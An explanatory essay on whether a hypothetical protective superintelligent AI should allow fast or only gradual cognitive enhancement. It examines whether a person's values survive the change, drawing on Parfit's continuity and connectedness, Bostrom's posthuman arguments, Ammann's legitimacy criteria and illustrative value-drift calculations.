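# Gradual or rapid enhancement under a protective AI, and whether people's values survive it

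## What the question is and what it assumes

Cognitive enhancement is the use of technology to improve a person's memory, reasoning, attention or other mental capacities. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether, and how much, people should want it. A narrower question concerns a hypothetical superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human in nearly every field, that protects humanity and could also make people much more intelligent. Should it do so as fast as they ask, or hold them to a pace at which they can grow without losing what they care about? A person's values depend on the same brain as her intelligence, so making her much more intelligent may also change what she cares about, and she may not mind the change.

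### One woman, two schedules

Suppose a protective AI offers a thirty-year-old woman a hundredfold increase in mental capacity, which is about 6.64 doublings. She would finish within a week at one doubling a day, but at one doubling every thirty years she would take about 200 years and be nearly 230 when she finished.

Gradual and rapid enhancement end at the same level, so the choice between them matters only if something besides that level matters. People who favour the slow schedule think that a woman who reaches it over two centuries could still be recognisably herself, in a way that she could not if she reached it next week. People who distrust the slow schedule reply that two centuries is enough time for her to lose everything she started with through a series of unnoticed changes. The disagreement depends largely on whether her values survive only if those she ends with overlap directly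 with those she started with (connectedness), or whether an unbroken chain of similar stages is enough (continuity).

Using a single number for cognitive enhancement is a simplification. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008) points out in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that cognitive functioning involves many capacities, that these interact, and that which mix is worth having depends on circumstances. It isn't obvious, for example, how much a person ought to forget. A hundredfold rise could mean that the woman thinks her old thoughts a hundred times faster, holds a hundred times as much in mind at once, or solves problems nobody alive can solve, and there is no reason to expect all of these changes to affect her values in the same way. The figure can't refer to IQ, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people, so a hundred times an IQ of 110 is meaningless. The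 figure is still useful for calculating the pace of enhancement.

### What the guardian changes

In this report, a guardian is an AI with both the power and the task of protecting humanity. Without one, there are strong reasons to enhance people quickly, or else to attend to something more urgent. Bostrom (2005), in *Transhumanist Values*, calls global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the enhancement project, since an extinct species cannot develop further. He also observes that 150,000 people die every day without having had access to the technology, which he takes as a reason, other things being equal, to move as quickly as possible. Beyond Bostrom's points, humanity might need cleverer people to survive its dangers, and a group that enhances itself slowly may lose out to one that moves faster.

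A guardian removes most of this pressure. It deals with the dangers and keeps people who enhance quickly from overrunning those who enhance slowly, and if it can also halt ageing, nobody has to die waiting. Only people who do not age can reach a hundredfold increase on the slow schedule. If the woman dies at eighty, she gets fewer than two doublings and ends at about three times the capacity she began with.

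The guardian could presumably also enforce a speed limit on every person on Earth, which no present government could do. A speed limit here means any rule that slows enhancement, such as a maximum rate or a waiting period. The scenario therefore raises the question of whether the guardian should impose one.

In a 2008 paper, Bostrom sorts the objections to becoming posthuman, which helps show how much the scenario assumes. People may object that nobody can create posthumans, that trying would cost or risk too much, that success would be bad for society, that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that *we* could not benefit even if those lives were as good as ours or better. The scenario assumes that the technology exists and that the guardian handles the hazards and the social damage. It also assumes that the guardian works as intended, which is an enormous assumption and a separate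 problem. That leaves mostly the last objection, whether an excellent posthuman life would be good for the particular woman who began the enhancement.

Bostrom thinks enhancement could be good for most people. Part of his argument is that people who already have a gift, such as for music, seem at least as eager for more of it as those who have less, so the desire for greater ability does not appear to fade near the top of the human range. He admits that this rests on anecdote and personal observation. He also notes that gifted people may be gifted partly because they were keen to begin with, which would make their keenness poor evidence of the gift's value.

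### Enhancement, moderate and radical, and the posthuman

In the ethics literature, "enhancement" usually has a medical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised November 2025) gives the standard definition: biomedical interventions that improve human form or functioning beyond what health requires. On this definition, whether a technology counts as an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win. Enhancements also improve particular capacities rather than whole persons, so they bring trade-offs, as when a longer life comes with longer frailty. The point about trade-offs still applies to the woman's case, but "biomedical" is too narrow for it, since some imaginable ways of enhancing a mind a hundredfold would replace the biology entirely.

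The philosopher Nicholas Agar's 2014 book *Truly Human Enhancement* draws the distinction that matters most here, between moderate and radical enhancement. Moderate enhancement takes an ability to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings", as quoted in the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Radical enhancement takes it to levels that greatly exceed this. Agar's examples of radical enhancement include running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years, and thinking a thousand times faster and more creatively than anyone does now. He concedes that the border is vague. His reviewer raises the harder problem that what is currently possible changes over time. What people can now work out with computers would have looked radical to somebody in the eighteenth century, and it is not clear that that person would have been right to condemn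 it.

Bostrom defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far above anything a present human can attain without new technology. He counts three: staying healthy and active, cognition, and emotion. A person of ordinary intelligence who stayed healthy and active for five centuries would therefore qualify. The woman at the end of either schedule qualifies through cognition. Nobody can say at which doubling she becomes posthuman, partly because there is no agreed scale and partly because it depends on where in the human range she began.

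Bostrom also describes what the transition might be like. At first the person concentrates better, sees connections that she used to miss, and is better company. Then she gives up four hours of nightly television for a jazz band and a first novel, and instead of spending weekends in the pub with old friends, she has new friends and a campaign for political prisoners. These changes are all within the natural human range. By her 170th birthday she invents art forms and speaks a descendant of English that can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have. Bostrom presents the early steps as improvement by any reasonable standard, and perhaps they are, but she has already lost her old friends at a stage that Agar would call moderate.

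### Four things that "gradual" can mean

The word "gradual" covers the rate of change, the size of each step, the total extent of the change, and the chance to stop or go back. These can vary independently, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others.

The rate of enhancement is separate from the size of its steps. If the woman's capacity grows smoothly, it rises by about 2.3 per cent a year on the slow schedule and about 3 per cent an hour on the fast one. These steps are nearly the same size, so anyone who thinks small steps protect her values has, so far, no reason to object to the fast schedule. Slow enhancement can also come in one large step. A guardian could respect the thirty-year rule by leaving her alone until her sixtieth birthday and then doubling her capacity overnight, which would not be gradual in any sense that helps her adjust.

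The extent of enhancement is independent of both. She might double once and stop, or reach a hundredfold increase, even if only by tiny steps over two centuries. If the trouble lies in what a mind of that size is like, going slowly would only delay it.

To stop, she needs time between steps to assess the changes, and a guardian that stops when she asks. Going back is harder, because a mind that has spent a century on thoughts too large for its old brain would lose those memories, and perhaps some attachments, by returning. She would also be making the decision while enhanced, when she may think little of her former state. A slow process with no way back could well be riskier than a fast one with a reliable way back.

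For some minds, even the rate of change is ambiguous. Bostrom's 2005 paper describes uploading, which means reproducing the detailed processes of a particular brain in a computer so that the person's mind runs there. Suppose the woman uploads and her mind runs about 11,000 times faster than before, so that she experiences thirty years in one calendar day. She can live through all two centuries of the slow schedule in a week, which makes the slow and rapid schedules the same process measured by different clocks. She would say she had changed slowly, while her sister would say she had become a stranger within a week. (The example is imperfect because running faster is itself an enhancement.) A rule written in calendar years would treat her very differently from one written in years of experience.

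### What enhancement can do today

Nothing now available comes near the example. The best-known brain implant, Neuralink's, reads neural activity and turns intended movements into commands for a computer. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports the company's announcement that more than 30 people have taken part so far and that the US regulator has approved its first pivotal trial, the kind whose results can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains experimental, and Neuralink is developing it for people with paralysis. According to company figures relayed in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), several participants have reached the 8 to 10 bits a second that an able-bodied person conveys with a mouse. That is a remarkable ability to restore to someone who cannot move, but the implant is a treatment that carries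 signals out of the brain and does not improve thinking.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard examples of enhancement include drugs to improve memory, mood and cognition, and Bostrom's everyday example is a cup of coffee. No known drug doubles anyone's general ability to reason, let alone multiplies it by a hundred.

Embryo selection is the newest of the three and the most contested. Companies rank embryos from in vitro fertilisation by polygenic scores, which add up thousands of small genetic influences on a trait. *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of regulation, names two firms that offer such testing for intelligence and calls the scores typically unreliable guides to an individual's future. A simulation in the essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo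 selection* puts the expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at about 6 IQ points. For comparison, one person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average. Better polygenic scores would raise the gain, but the essay also finds that it soon levels off as the number of embryos grows. Selection may also involve trade-offs. *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (Ishii, 2026) cites research that links higher IQ causally to a greater risk of Parkinson's disease. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that clinics should not offer polygenic screening at this time. Because embryo selection changes which child is born and does not alter an existing mind, it puts nobody's values at risk in the way that the woman's are.

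### The main positions

Some people think the woman should go slowly. Bostrom leans this way when he writes that a "careful, incremental exploration of the posthuman realm" may be indispensable, because people may not know which parts of themselves they would give up until they understand the options better.

Agar thinks she should stop at moderate enhancement, whatever the speed. He argues that a chip as powerful as the chess computer Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million positions a second, might let her play the machine on equal terms, but she would miss the experience Garry Kasparov had of developing his talent over the years. He also fears that radically enhanced people would acquire a higher moral status than everyone else and could then justify sacrificing the rest. His reviewer finds both arguments too speculative to be very convincing.

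On a third view, she chooses the speed. Bostrom holds that people should have the right to choose which enhancements they use, if any, with possible exceptions where the choice heavily affects others. He cites eugenics and Soviet totalitarianism as reasons to distrust central plans for better people, and a guardian that set one pace for everybody would be imposing a highly centralized plan. Bostrom's writings therefore support both going slowly and letting people choose, and these conflict when someone chooses to be enhanced within a week.

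The remaining proposal is to base the rule on people's extrapolated wishes, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had matured further. This is similar to the philosopher David Lewis's theory of value, which Bostrom borrows. It holds that something is a value for you if you would want to want it when you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. On that theory, some posthuman goods may already be among the woman's values, although she cannot yet appreciate them. But she cannot be perfectly acquainted with a posthuman life before she has lived one, so the guardian would have to work out what she would want to want.

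## What it means for a person's values to be continuous

A guardian tasked with protecting the woman's values needs a standard for telling whether they have survived. The most useful concepts for this come from the debate over personal identity, which asks what makes somebody the same person at different times. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, starts from direct psychological connections, such as those between a memory and the original experience, or between an intention and the later act that carries it out. There is also a direct connection when a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature persists. Suikkanen, in *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories*, includes values in the list, so the concepts apply to them with little adjustment.

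Two people are connected when these direct connections hold between them, and connectedness comes in degrees. There may be several thousand connections between the woman today and the woman yesterday, and perhaps a handful between her and the girl she was at five. Parfit calls connectedness *strong* when the number of connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The woman is continuous with the five-year-old if strong connectedness held from each day to the next, even if the two have few or no direct connections.

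*Future Minds* (Schneider, 2008) retells an example that the philosopher Thomas Reid gave in 1785. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general who remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. A chain of memory links the general to the boy, although no direct memory does. Values can change in the same way. Suppose the boy cares about his brothers, the officer about his brothers and his regiment, and the general about his regiment and his pension. He never gives up all his values at once, but as a general he cares about nothing that he cared about as a boy.

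Parfit bases personal identity on continuity because identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C) and strong connectedness is not. But he calls connectedness "more important both in theory and in practice". The philosopher Sauchelli explains that, on Parfit's view, it can be rational to care about one's future selves in proportion to how connected one is to them. The woman could then reasonably care less about the 230-year-old at the end of the slow schedule than about herself next year, even though an unbroken chain leads from one to the other.

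### How much is left after fifty years

Suppose that 99.99 per cent of what a person values carries over from each day to the next. Every pair of consecutive days then easily passes Parfit's threshold. Yet less than half of the original values remain after about nineteen years, and about 16 per cent remain after fifty years, or about 18,262 days (0.9999^18,262 ≈ 0.161). On the slow schedule, the woman would have a third of her original values left at the end of her first doubling and about 0.07 per cent after 200 years. These figures exclude any changes caused by the enhancement itself.

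The 99.99 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the calculation makes strong assumptions. It treats values as items of equal weight that a person either has or lacks. It also assumes that each value has the same one-in-ten-thousand chance of disappearing every day, whatever has happened to the others, and that a lost value never comes back.

People's values don't change independently. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four longitudinal studies, which differed in country, language, life situation and the time between measurements. When one value became more important to people, compatible values rose slightly and conflicting values fell. Linked losses leave the average at 16 per cent, but people vary more around it, so one person keeps nearly everything while another loses a whole cluster of values. However, the studies measured changes in how important a value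 was, which are milder than losing it.

Two other changes to the assumptions matter more. If 99.999 per cent of the woman's values survive each day, 83 per cent remain after fifty years and 48 per cent after two hundred. If instead half of her values never change and the other half disappear at twice the original rate, the loss on the first day is the same as before, but 51 per cent remain after fifty years instead of 16. So whether she still has many of her original values after two centuries depends mostly on whether some of them hardly ever change, which a daily check would have trouble detecting.

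This calculation is awkward for people who favour the slow schedule. Suppose the losses come from the enhancement rather than the passing of time, and each doubling destroys 10 per cent of her values. A hundredfold increase then leaves her with about half of them, whether it takes a week or two centuries. The slow schedule adds 200 years of ordinary change. If she keeps 99.99 per cent of her values each day, that change would reduce the remaining half to about 0.03 per cent of the values she started with. Slowness makes it easy to keep the chain unbroken, but it improves connectedness with the starting point only if a slower doubling destroys less than a fast one, by enough to make up for the extra time.

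Continuity can hold even when a person loses almost all her values. Suppose the woman doubled her capacity every day and lost half her values with each doubling. She would just about pass Parfit's threshold each morning, so a guardian that checked only for continuity would allow the enhancement, but she would finish the week with 1 per cent of her original values.

Declining enhancement does not avoid the problem either. The lecture notes *Parfit on Identity and Continuity* list one of Parfit's thought experiments, about immortal bodies whose personalities shift. Anyone a protective AI keeps alive for centuries may change in the same way.

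### Surviving is not the same as keeping one's values

People sometimes say that a man is no longer the same person after an accident. Parfit points out that this isn't a contradiction, because the sentence refers to two kinds of sameness. The man is numerically the same, meaning he is still the same individual, but he is qualitatively different, like a white billiard ball that has been painted red. Parfit might likewise believe that he will not be the same person after he marries, but he would still survive the marriage. The woman could lose every value she has and still be alive, because she would be numerically the same person.

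Values can also outlast the person who has them. In another of Parfit's cases, a scanner on Earth records the exact state of all a man's cells, and a machine on Mars builds a replica from the recording. The scanner leaves the man alive but damages his heart, and he learns that he will die within days. He talks by video to the replica, who loves the man's wife, means to bring up their children with her, and will finish the book the man is writing. It consoles the man a little that all his values will survive in the replica. Parfit argues that this prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, but many people would find it hard to agree if they were the one dying.

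A guardian could preserve a person's life or her values without preserving the other. Neither alone seems enough. Parfit (1982) observes that people who kept their identity but lost all psychological continuity could not act, plan or even think, so bare survival is not worth much. But a woman who asks to become cleverer wants to be cleverer herself, not to be replaced by a cleverer person who has her values.

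The cause of the change may also matter. On the narrowest version of Parfit's account, a person's character can change radically and still be continuous if the causes are normal ones, such as deliberate effort, growing older or a natural response to experience. It is not continuous if abnormal interference, such as direct tampering with the brain, causes "radical and unwanted changes". Cognitive enhancement is tampering with the brain, but the woman wants it, so this wording doesn't settle her case. Parfit himself thinks the cause matters little. He compares continuity with an abnormal cause to an artificial eye, which might not give its owner sight in the strict sense but would be just as good.

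### Whether a radical upgrade enhances the person who chose it

Schneider thinks the identity problem threatens the whole case for radical enhancement. People mostly enhance themselves for their own development. If the change removes something essential to them, then "the enhancement does not really enhance you", because the sharper mind will belong to somebody else. Knowingly choosing such a change would be a kind of suicide. A person therefore needs to know what is essential to her before she can tell whether an upgrade is good for her.

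Transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond present human limits, usually hold that a person is a pattern of memories, dispositions and ways of processing information. Schneider argues against this with a case adapted from Parfit. Scientists scan an astronaut's brain, destroy it, and build a copy on a distant planet. If they had left her brain intact, she would still be on Earth, and the copy would plainly not be her. Who the copy is can't depend on whether someone else lives or dies, so the copy isn't the astronaut even when her brain is destroyed, although it has exactly her pattern.

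Schneider then uses this reasoning against gradual change. Suppose a doctor replaces 1 per cent of a patient's neurons with silicon ones at every visit. After the first visit, the patient is clearly still the same person. After the hundredth, all his neurons are new but the pattern is the old one, as with the astronaut's copy, so by the same reasoning he is a replica. But no single visit could have turned him into one, and she infers that something is deeply wrong with the pattern view.

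That inference is open to doubt. Suikkanen describes a similar case from Parfit, in which cells like Greta Garbo's replace a man's cells a few at a time. The man still exists in the early stages but not in the last. Parfit holds that in between there is no answer to whether he still exists, even for someone who knows all the facts about his body and mind. If Parfit is right, we should expect there to be no critical percentage. Schneider also suggests a more sympathetic version of the pattern view, on which an enhancement is safe if it mimics the way brains naturally change. This would favour gradual enhancement, but she doubts that it would permit a chip for working memory or a new sense such as echolocation, let alone a hundredfold increase.

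Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, traces the worry that a person might not survive enhancement to Aristotle, who asks whether a man should wish for his friend to become a god. Aristotle answers that he should not, because the friend would have to remain the man he was in order to benefit. Walker adds that a person's right to enhance herself covers only changes she would survive. If she would not survive the change, she can't consent on behalf of the posthuman who replaces her, any more than she could consent for a stranger.

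Walker's reply is that Aristotle's example may be persuasive only because one imagines the friend turning into a god in an instant. If the friend grew a little wiser every day for decades, hardly anyone would think that he had died along the way. On this view, which Walker calls gradualism, nobody has a right to become posthuman overnight, but people do have a right to a series of small interventions that gets them there. (Slowness is also one of seven conditions that Bostrom lists for surviving the transition.)

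Walker then questions his own reply. He imagines a species whose newborns turn into adults overnight at two days old, fully fluent in their language and culture. It would be odd to tell these adults that each of them had replaced a baby, and nobody mourns a caterpillar when it becomes a butterfly. Perhaps people connect survival with slow change only because they have seen no other kind. I think this point about identity deserves to be taken seriously, though Walker offers it as a question, not a proof.

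 It tells us less about values, because a two-day-old has hardly any to lose, whereas the woman has had thirty years to acquire hers.

Weir (2024) argues in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* that the usual case for becoming posthuman depends on two incompatible views. On the intuitive view, identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. If a surgeon replaced half your brain with silicon, either you would wake up afterwards or somebody else would. On the revisionary view, identity consists only in degrees of psychological or physical continuity, and when the degree is middling, whether you are the same person is partly a matter of choice. Transhumanists appeal to the revisionary view to show that people could survive uploading. But they also promise readers that they themselves will escape death and enjoy the future, and Weir follows Parfit in thinking that such concern for one's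 own survival makes sense only on the intuitive view.

Someone who holds the intuitive view might defend gradual replacement with an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, which Weir discusses. It begins by replacing 1 per cent of the brain with silicon. You would survive that, and each further step is just like it, so you would survive them all. Weir answers that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100 per cent. Unlike the Lego, the silicon performs the functions of the neurons it replaces, but that difference helps only if one already assumes that preserving those functions preserves the person. Chalmers also claims that you would survive if the process were sped up until it took seconds. If he is right, gradual and instant replacement are both safe, so the speed makes no difference.

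Weir doubts that a superintelligent AI could settle the matter. If identity is a further fact, independent of everything physical and psychological, then no computation on physical and psychological data will reveal it, and a protective AI would know no more about it than anyone else.

He concludes that both views support modest enhancement. People who value continuities have reason to keep them strong, and people who believe in a further fact have reason not to risk losing it. His argument is about replacing the whole nervous system, and he leaves open how far it applies to milder changes. It also concerns how much people change, not how quickly. A person can value her continuities but value other things more, so having a reason to keep them strong does not commit her to staying roughly as she is.

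### Three tests for a change of values

Some changes in a person's values are losses, while others are what people hope for from a long life. Value drift is a change that the person did not intend and would not have approved beforehand. Learning is a change she makes because she has found something out. Moral improvement also requires that the new values be better. Three tests might help tell these apart: whether the earlier self approves of the change, whether the later self does, and whether the process that produced it was legitimate.

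Nora Ammann, who has written about how AI systems might alter what people value, borrows the idea of a legitimate process from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, whatever one thinks of its policies. She asks how a change of values came about instead of whether the new values are good, because the change also alters the standards by which the person would judge it. Her main criteria are how far the person directed the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it.

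Ammann illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it dull but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley watches whatever an algorithm recommends and is obsessed with jazz a few weeks later. Daniel's change is legitimate, Elsa's is not, and Finley's lies somewhere in between. Nobody forced Finley, but the algorithm may have exploited their habits and weakened their ability to stop.

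The three tests give these results in four standard cases:

| Case | Earlier self approves? | Later self approves? | Legitimate process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious convert | Usually not | Yes | Yes, if he looked into it freely and could have left |
| Addict | No | Often not | No, because the drug weakens his ability to stop |
| Reformed slaveholder | No | Yes | Yes, if argument and testimony changed his mind |
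| Person brainwashed into contentment | No | Yes | No |

The addict is the easiest case. Parfit (1973, *Later selves and moral principles*) imagines a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse when he begs, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. An addict who is happy with his addiction would pass the test of later approval, but his approval would give little reassurance.

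In each of the other three cases, the earlier self objects to the change and the later self is glad of it, so their opinions alone can't distinguish the cases. A guardian that required the earlier self's approval would prevent the slaveholder's reform, and one that accepted the later self's approval would permit the brainwashing. Only the test of legitimacy separates the brainwashed person from the slaveholder. Agar has a related worry that radical enhancement may be irreversible because the changed person no longer wants to go back.

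But legitimacy doesn't distinguish the slaveholder from the convert, or moral improvement from moral decline. Parfit's paper gives an example of decline. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman, a socialist, expects to inherit vast estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. He hasn't been drugged or indoctrinated by a cult, and his judgement is sound.

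The Russian's results match the slaveholder's. The young man objects, the older man approves, and nothing went wrong in between. Most readers will still think the slaveholder improved and the Russian did not, because they believe that owning people is wrong and that giving the land to the peasants was admirable. None of the three tests depends on either belief. A guardian that applied only these tests could stop brainwashing, but it would have to let people grow worse as well as better.

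A protective AI that applied Ammann's criterion of self-determination would also have to refuse some changes that look like improvements. Ammann accepts that the criterion would rule out pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless the process somehow respected each person's say. She presents self-determination as a starting point and wants to test it against parenting and education, where adults shape children's values long before the children can direct that process themselves.

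A reader of Ammann's work raised an objection that bears on the speed of enhancement. Some worthwhile changes may be like crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might sensibly choose such a change, knowing that she could not interrupt it. Ammann is drawn to this argument, but she distrusts the usual justification, that an idealised, better-informed version of the person would approve. There may be several such versions, and nobody knows what they would accept.

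A single overnight operation that gave the woman a hundredfold increase would be a bridge of this kind. One doubling a day need not be, if she could review the results each morning and call off the rest. The legitimacy test supports a real opportunity to stop, which takes some time but perhaps not thirty years. Even with pauses, small mistakes in what she approves can accumulate over many steps. She also faces Daniel's difficulty on a larger scale. He had what the philosopher Agnes Callard calls a proleptic reason, one that rests on a value he could not yet fully grasp. But he could go to a concert and listen, whereas she can't sample a posthuman life in advance.

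### What has to persist

On one view, the values that matter most are attachments to particular people, places and projects. Parfit quotes a passage in which Proust's narrator dreads losing the friends he loves, and dreads even more that one day he will not feel it as a loss. The narrator calls this a death of the self, followed by the resurrection of a different one. On this view, the woman's values have not survived if she no longer cares about her sister, even if she cares about sisters in general and gives generously to them. But ordinary people outgrow friends, homes and careers, and few of them regard every such loss as a death of the self. Requiring all attachments to persist would imply that most people's values do not survive a normal life.

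A second answer is that a person's general principles must persist. The Russian takes this view when he calls his ideals essential to him. A person can keep the same principles while acting on them very differently. The slaveholder, for example, may always have believed that cruelty to people is wrong and changed his mind only about who counts as a person. But a principle can be so general that keeping it guarantees very little. "Do what is right" would survive almost any change in a person's other values, and the Russian's older self could probably affirm it while asking for his land back.

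The remaining possibility is that a person's values are continuous if she keeps the same way of revising her attachments and principles, which includes what she counts as a reason, whom she listens to, and how readily she admits a mistake. This explains why the slaveholder's reform seems to be his own and the brainwashed person's contentment does not. It also allows a person to grow into values that she can't yet imagine. But cognitive enhancement changes the way a person revises her values. A woman who reasons a hundred times better will weigh reasons differently, so she could not be enhanced at all if her way of revising had to stay the same. The most one can ask is that each change to it be one she would endorse by her current way of revising, and even then, enough changes might leave her with any values at all.

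None of the three seems sufficient alone. A guardian could combine them by letting the woman choose, at thirty, a few attachments and principles to keep, and leaving the rest to her judgement as it develops. In the earlier calculation, these values would have almost no daily loss, and they would keep her connected to her starting point at any speed. But the slaveholder, given the same offer before his reform, might well have chosen to keep his belief in his right to own slaves.

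## Growing from child to adult as the model for further growth

Parents expect a seven-year-old to outgrow most of what she cares about, and they would worry if she did not. They do not ask her to choose the attachments and principles she will keep for life. Every adult has been through this large mental change, and few think it was a mistake. Bostrom takes growing up as the model for becoming posthuman, which explains the title of his 2008 paper, *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*.

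### The argument step by step

Bostrom is answering people who think that nobody could benefit from becoming posthuman, because the posthuman would be somebody else. His answer has five steps:

1. Growing up changes a mind enormously. An adult has vastly greater cognitive capacities than she had as an infant, and a different emotional life. She has also lost some abilities, such as learning a new language without an accent.
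2. It is not bad for a child to grow up.
3. So a change that is no more profound than growing up is not bad merely because it is profound.
4. Some ways of becoming posthuman are no more profound than growing up.
5. So those ways of becoming posthuman are not bad for that reason.

The third step rests on a dilemma about what "the same person" means. It could mean the same individual, life story, character or core traits. By a generous standard for any of these, an adult is the same person as the child she was, and a posthuman can be the same person as the adult she was. By a strict standard, the posthuman may be a different person from the adult, but then the adult is also a different person from the child, and we don't think growing up was a misfortune for the child.

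Bostrom makes a similar reply to Walter Glannon, who argued in 2002 that a life of 200 years or more would be undesirable. Glannon bases identity on connectedness, which he thinks could not span about 200 years, roughly the length of the slow schedule. Bostrom answers that some projects could occupy a person for centuries, that old people often remember their early adulthood quite well, and that better memory would solve the problem of forgetting. He adds that Glannon's reasoning would make it undesirable for a small child to grow up, since adults don't remember being small and small children have no plans for the decades ahead. He thinks it can be good to survive and keep developing even if the links to one's earlier self eventually weaken.

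Someone who cares about preserving values could accept all of this and still object to the woman's enhancement. Bostrom argues that losing touch with an earlier self need not be bad for a person, but that doesn't mean her values will survive. Almost nothing that a three-year-old cares about survives to adulthood, and adults don't mind the loss. If enhancement follows the same model, she would lose nearly all her current values and not mind.

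The fourth step is also weak in the woman's case, because Bostrom asserts it without much argument. It is easy to accept for somebody who becomes posthuman by staying healthy for centuries. Bostrom says the case is perhaps less clear-cut for radical cognitive enhancement, which is what she wants. Nobody has a scale for comparing a hundredfold increase with a baby's development.

The argument also doesn't establish how fast she should grow. Suppose, for illustration, that growing up is a hundredfold increase over twenty years, or one doubling about every three years. That is ten times as fast as the slow schedule and about 1,100 times slower than the fast one, so childhood is not much of a precedent for either.

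### Seven conditions for remaining the same person

Bostrom lists seven conditions under which he thinks the case for remaining the same person is strongest. Growing from child to adult, which he uses as a model for further growth, does not meet several of them.

| Condition | Does growing up meet it? | Does speed matter? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) She gains or improves capacities and sacrifices none | No, most people lose the ability to pick up an accent | Not directly |
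| (b) The change is gradual, over an extended period | Yes, it takes about two decades | Yes, by definition |
| (c) She freely and competently chooses each step | No | Yes, she needs time to judge one step before choosing the next |
| (d) Her new capacities still let her use the old ones from time to time | Mostly | Not directly |
| (e) She keeps her old memories, and many of her basic desires and dispositions | Not those of early childhood | Either way, since a long process leaves more time to forget |
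| (f) She keeps many of her old relationships | Family usually, playmates seldom | Either way, since she may outpace her friends or outlive them |
| (g) The change fits her life story and her idea of herself | Not for an infant, who has neither | Probably, since making sense of a change takes time |

One of Bostrom's examples shows why gradual change is not enough. He imagines an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, who gradually turns into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have the better life, but it is unclear whether Bloggs gets to live it, because all his memories, goals and skills have gone. The conditions on keeping old capacities, memories and desires rule this out. The condition on using old capacities guards against a subtler loss. The woman might still be able to follow a folk song but find it so simple that she never listens to one again. Bostrom doubts this would happen, since people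 who have learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs and even birdsong.

Under the remaining conditions, she chooses each step, so the enhancement is something she does. She also keeps her relationships, so people who knew her before can tell her if she has become cold or strange. Finally, the change fits her life story, so she can explain why she wanted it and how it followed from what she was already doing.

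The condition closest to values surviving is that the person keeps many of her basic desires and dispositions. A guardian would know from this what to check but not how to bring it about, and "many" doesn't specify which desires and dispositions matter.

Bostrom thinks that posthuman capacities could in principle meet all seven conditions, but that enough of what matters about a person's identity could survive even if some were not fully met. He does not say which conditions a person could do without. He also thinks we should not hold technological change to a stricter standard than migration, a change of career or religious conversion.

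That comparison makes it harder to insist on going slowly. People can emigrate in a day or convert to a religion in an afternoon, and we don't tell them to spread the change over decades so that they remain themselves. However, Bostrom asks only whether the change could be good for the person, and sets risks and side effects aside. A guardian could agree with him about identity and still be stricter about altering brains than about emigration, because an emigrant who regrets moving can usually go home.

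### The life that Bostrom describes

Bostrom tells a story about someone who gives up television and the pub for a jazz band, and goes on to a posthuman 170th birthday. The story gives some idea of which values he expects to last. Early on, she is astonished by how many beliefs she had held without considering the evidence. Gossip magazines still amuse her, though in a different way, and she gets more out of Proust. She feels more warmth towards the people she loves and can still be angry when anger is justified.

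By 170 she listens to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak. She plays a game that combines dance, humour and virtual reality and is more fun than anything she did in her first hundred years. She still helps people who suffer misfortunes and belongs to an organisation that works to reduce the suffering of wild animals. On the slow schedule, a woman who started at thirty would have about 25 times her original capacity by that age.

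Her general concerns survive and grow. She loves music throughout, and her sympathy extends from political prisoners to animals. Her particular attachments are less durable. Her friends from the pub are long gone, and Bostrom mentions nobody at the birthday whom she knew at the start. The story would reassure someone who thinks principles must persist, but not someone who thinks attachments must. It also fits poorly with Bostrom's own condition about keeping old relationships.

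The posthuman in this story also cares about things that Bostrom's readers already admire. He could hardly have written it otherwise, and he grants that we can imagine only a little of posthuman life. One attractive example is enough to support his claim that becoming posthuman *could* be very good for most people. But a guardian deciding what to permit would need to know how often enhancement turns out this way.

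### How childhood differs from enhancement

The most important difference is that a small child, like Walker's newborns, has few settled values to lose. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account, in which valuing something has four parts: you believe that it is good, you respond to it emotionally, you see it as giving you reasons to act, and you think that these attitudes are warranted. The thirty-year-old woman values her sister in all four ways, while a two-year-old who screams for her blanket responds to it emotionally but has no opinion about whether the blanket deserves that response.

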